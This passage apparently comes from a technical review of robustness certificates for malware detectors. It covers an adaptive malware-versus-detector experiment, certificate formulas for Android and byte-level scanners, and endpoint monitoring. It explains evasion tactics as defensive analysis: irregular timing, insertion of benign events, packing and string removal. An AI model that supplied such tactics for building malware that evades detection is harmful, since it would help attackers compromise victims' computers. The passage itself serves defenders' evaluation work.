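These cases include insertion, general rewriting and new programs. A robustness certificate does not address new programs, because they have no original version that the detector flagged. Whether a detector catches them depends on how well it generalises.

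### Four rounds between malware and a behavioural detector

Most evasion studies attack a detector that does not respond. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built adaptive Linux malware and a detector to find it, then ran several rounds in which each side could use earlier results. The detector looked for suspicious timing every 90 seconds, swept the computer for the malware's files less often, and killed what it found.

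| Round | Defence | Variants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Rules and signatures | 6, each at two levels of monitoring | No alerts |
| R2 | Timing checks, with file sweeps every 300 seconds | 9 | All killed |
| G0 | Timing checks, with the sweep delayed to 900 seconds | 8 | Longest survival 468 seconds |
| G1 | Timing checks, with a sweep at 480 seconds | 8 | One survived all three 10-minute runs |

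The timing check divided the standard deviation of the gaps between a program's actions by their mean. Benign programs tend to work in bursts, so their ratio is usually high, and the detector flagged ratios below 1.5. In the last round, every variant with more irregular timing scored above 1.5. The variant that survived every run also kept its files somewhere the sweep did not flag.

An attacker can change a program's timing or file locations without changing which calls it makes or their order. A threat model that covers only sequence edits would miss both changes, even though the detector relied on timing and file locations.

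The results come from a small experiment in which one person built both sides. Three survivals in three runs are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 37%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Luo credits the combination to blind selection, but had already decided which settings could vary in that round. Luo also attributes the deaths of the irregularly timed variants to the file sweep, although one variant had a median death time of 378 seconds, about 100 seconds before the sweep was due.

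Luo's proposed answer to irregular timing is to count unusual events over a longer period. If a share q_b of benign events looks unusual and the share for malware is higher by Δ, the number of malware events needed for detection is

N = (z_α + z_π)² q_b(1 − q_b) / Δ²,

where z_α and z_π set the false alarm and detection rates for the test. With q_b = 2.7%, Δ = 6.3 percentage points, a one-in-a-million false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, N is about 240. Slowing down does not reduce this number, although a detector that starts counting afresh in each window may never reach it.

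Inserting benign events does weaken the test, because the test compares the count with what it expects from the total number of events. In Luo's timing experiment, the malware made about 352 events and exceeded the benign average by 7.3 standard deviations. Multiplying the total number of events by c divides this by √c. Luo predicts that evasion would need a c of 10 to 20, but at the one-in-a-million setting the formula gives only

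(7.3 / 4.75)² ≈ 2.4.

Adding about 1.4 benign events for each malware event would bring the average result down to the threshold. Luo had planned an experiment to test this but had not reported results. A defence against timing changes can therefore be vulnerable to insertion, so a threat model has to cover both.

### A procedure for choosing

A defender can work from the attacker's options to a defence in five steps.

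1. List what the attacker controls, including the source code, any packer, the timing and the way work is divided between processes.
2. Make each kind of change to some test programs and record how the detector's input changes. This will reveal effects such as loops and length limits.
3. Mark an edit as unlimited if the attacker can make many more of them at little cost.
4. Choose a defence for each kind of edit. If none covers it, change what the detector reads.
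5. Test the remaining gaps with attacks designed for that defence.

Step 4 can mislead a defender who runs two certified detectors and flags a program if either one does. Suppose one is certified against unlimited insertion and the other against any 137 edits. Neither certificate covers an attacker who appends 1,000 bytes and replaces one existing byte. Covering that attack requires a single detector certified against both kinds of change together.

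### A static byte scanner

For a scanner that reads the bytes of Windows programs, the procedure might give these results.

| Attacker's option | Change to the bytes | Amount | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append data | Insertion at the end, plus a few header bytes | Unlimited | Non-negative network |
| Change settings or header fields | Substitution | Often tens of bytes | Random deletion |
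| Move code within the file | All kinds | Tens of kilobytes | Training on attacked files |
| Pack the program | Nearly every byte | Unlimited | Unpack it or run it |
| Rebuild from source | All kinds | Unlimited | Run it |

Certificates cover only the first two options, and only when the attacker uses them separately. Training on attacked files helps against moved code but gives no guarantee. The defender needs a different input for the last two, so the scanner should not treat a packed file as safe just because it found nothing suspicious, and can send it to a sandbox.

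The defender could also flag every packed file, but whether this is reasonable depends on the platform. *MALET & Katalina* found signs of packing in only six of the undetected macOS files, so the rule might cause few false alarms on macOS. It would cause many more on Windows, where ordinary developers also use packers.

A properly built monotone scanner can still make simple attacks harder. For example, someone who buys finished malware would gain nothing by appending text to it. But the packer UPX is free and needs no source code, so even this buyer can make changes that no byte-level certificate covers.

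### An Android feature-set detector

A detector such as MalSets reads an app as a set of strings, and the attacker can add as many strings as they like. Some strings are names the developer chose, so renaming a component removes one string and adds another. Obfuscation tools can hide many strings at once.

Some strings are harder to remove than others. An app that sends text messages directly has to request permission from Android, but its developer can freely change a web address or the name of a screen. The defender should therefore measure how much malware the detector still catches without the strings that developers can freely change. Dropping those strings altogether would make the detector more robust but less accurate.

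Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their threat model, but the design of MalSets allows a simple certificate for it. Each channel keeps the largest value that any string gives it. If an attacker removes any r strings, the largest remaining value in channel j is at least the original (r + 1)th largest value, written vⱼ(r + 1). With non-negative channel values and positive weights wⱼ, the score after removal is therefore at least

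b + Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(r + 1),

counting a missing value as zero. If this is still above the threshold, the app stays flagged after any r removals. Added strings can only raise the score, so the same certificate covers r deletions or replacements combined with unlimited insertion.

Suppose a detector has two channels, each with weight 1, and flags scores of at least 3.5. An app has three strings with values (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 1). The largest values in each channel are 3 and 2, so the app scores 5. The second-largest are 2 and 1, so the formula guarantees a score of only 3 after one removal, which is below the threshold and too low for a certificate. But checking each removal separately gives scores of 4, 4 and 5, so the app would stay flagged whichever string the attacker removed.

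For a typical app with 200 strings, covering every removal of one string takes 200 checks, and covering every removal of two takes 19,900. These checks take little compute because the detector has already calculated the channel values. It is not yet known how many malicious apps would pass. An obfuscation tool that hides half of an app's strings would exceed any small limit on removals, so the defender should test the detector against such tools directly.

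### An endpoint monitor

An endpoint monitor records what programs do on the computer it protects. Malware that stays inactive in a sandbox still has to act on the victim's computer to do harm, but the monitor must recognise it early enough to limit the damage.

The attacker can add any number of calls, including inside loops, and can change the timing freely. An attacker with the source code can also replace calls, reorder independent ones and split the work between processes. If the monitor keeps a separate trace for each process, splitting the work or injecting code into another process removes calls from the original trace. These options favour a monotone detector that reads the joined traces of related processes, records effects instead of function names where possible, and ignores the order of independent actions.

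A monotone detector also stops an attacker from using inserted calls to get further through an attack before the alert. Suppose the monitor flags the original malware when it encrypts its third document. However many calls the attacker adds, the trace at that point still contains everything that led to the original alert, so the monitor raises the alert no later than the third encryption. The added calls can still make the program slower.

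The monitor needs detailed events to be accurate. On ADFA-LD, a public collection of Linux traces that contain only system-call numbers, Luo's model caught 31.6% of attacks on average with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. An older kind of neural network caught 32.2%, which suggests the input was the main limitation.

Luo also tested richer records from Windows computers, which included process names and network addresses. The model caught an average of 63.4% of attack events, but only 22.7% on one of the computers attacked in the stealthiest campaign. It was trained on one day's data and raised no false alarms on other data from the same period, yet about a week later its false alarm rate was between 4.7% and 24.4%. Luo attributes the rise to gradual change in normal activity, but that can't fully explain it, because the rate was highest on the first of the three later days. Whatever the cause,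 defenders need to keep measuring false alarms after deployment.

Some gaps would remain, such as code injected into a process that the monitor doesn't link to the malware and actions that the recorder misses. The defender should test these gaps with modified programs and let the attacker respond to the defence. Testing against a fixed set of products is much less informative. Luo's malware caused no alerts under four security products running at once, but Luo had turned off Defender's cloud submission, and Microsoft says a sizeable part of its protection runs in the cloud.

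### Insertion-only or general edits

Assuming insertion only is most justified when attackers reuse programs they cannot rebuild. Adding material to such programs is much easier than removing it, and it can work very well, as the Cylance case showed. A defence against insertion also covers any amount of added material, so the attacker gains nothing from adding more. An edit-distance certificate of 137 bytes would not have covered the long video game strings used against Cylance.

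General edits are the safer assumption when attackers have source code or a packer. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues excluded source code changes because they considered them less realistic. That may be fair for many attackers who buy malware, but it is less fair for those who develop it, and language models make rewriting code easier for both groups.

The right assumption also depends on the detector's input. Packing, for example, replaces nearly every byte of a file but does little more than add calls to its execution trace. Assuming that attackers only insert is therefore a poor choice for a byte scanner, even against unskilled attackers. For a trace detector, the assumption is reasonable if attackers cannot change how the program works. Malware developers can, so a trace detector facing them also has to allow for replaced, reordered and missing calls.

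Where the accuracy is acceptable, a defender can use a guarantee that covers any number of insertions as a minimum, then add protection against the other edits attackers can make. A certificate for a small edit distance, used instead, would cover more kinds of edit but not the easiest attack, which is to add a lot of material.

### How to report a certificate

A certificate should specify which edits it covers, how many, and in what unit. "Robust to 137 changes" could refer to bytes, instructions or calls. For random deletion, a fuller statement would be: "At least half of the test files have a certificate against any mixture of up to 137 inserted, deleted or substituted bytes. The detector reads only the first 2 MB of each file, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence."

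The report should also give the false alarm rate and the share of malware missed, both measured at the same threshold as the certificate. In the random deletion example, these were 0.5% and 6.8%.

Detection and false alarm rates have to come from the same test, as Luo's headline result shows. *Whetstones* reports that the detector caught 93% of the malware's events with a false alarm rate of 3.84%, but the false alarm rate comes from a separate test on new computers. When Luo measured both rates for the full system, the false alarm rate was 24.7%. The rates are per event, not per program, so a computer that recorded 100,000 benign events a day would produce 3,840 false alarms a day at 3.84% and 24,700 at 24.7%.
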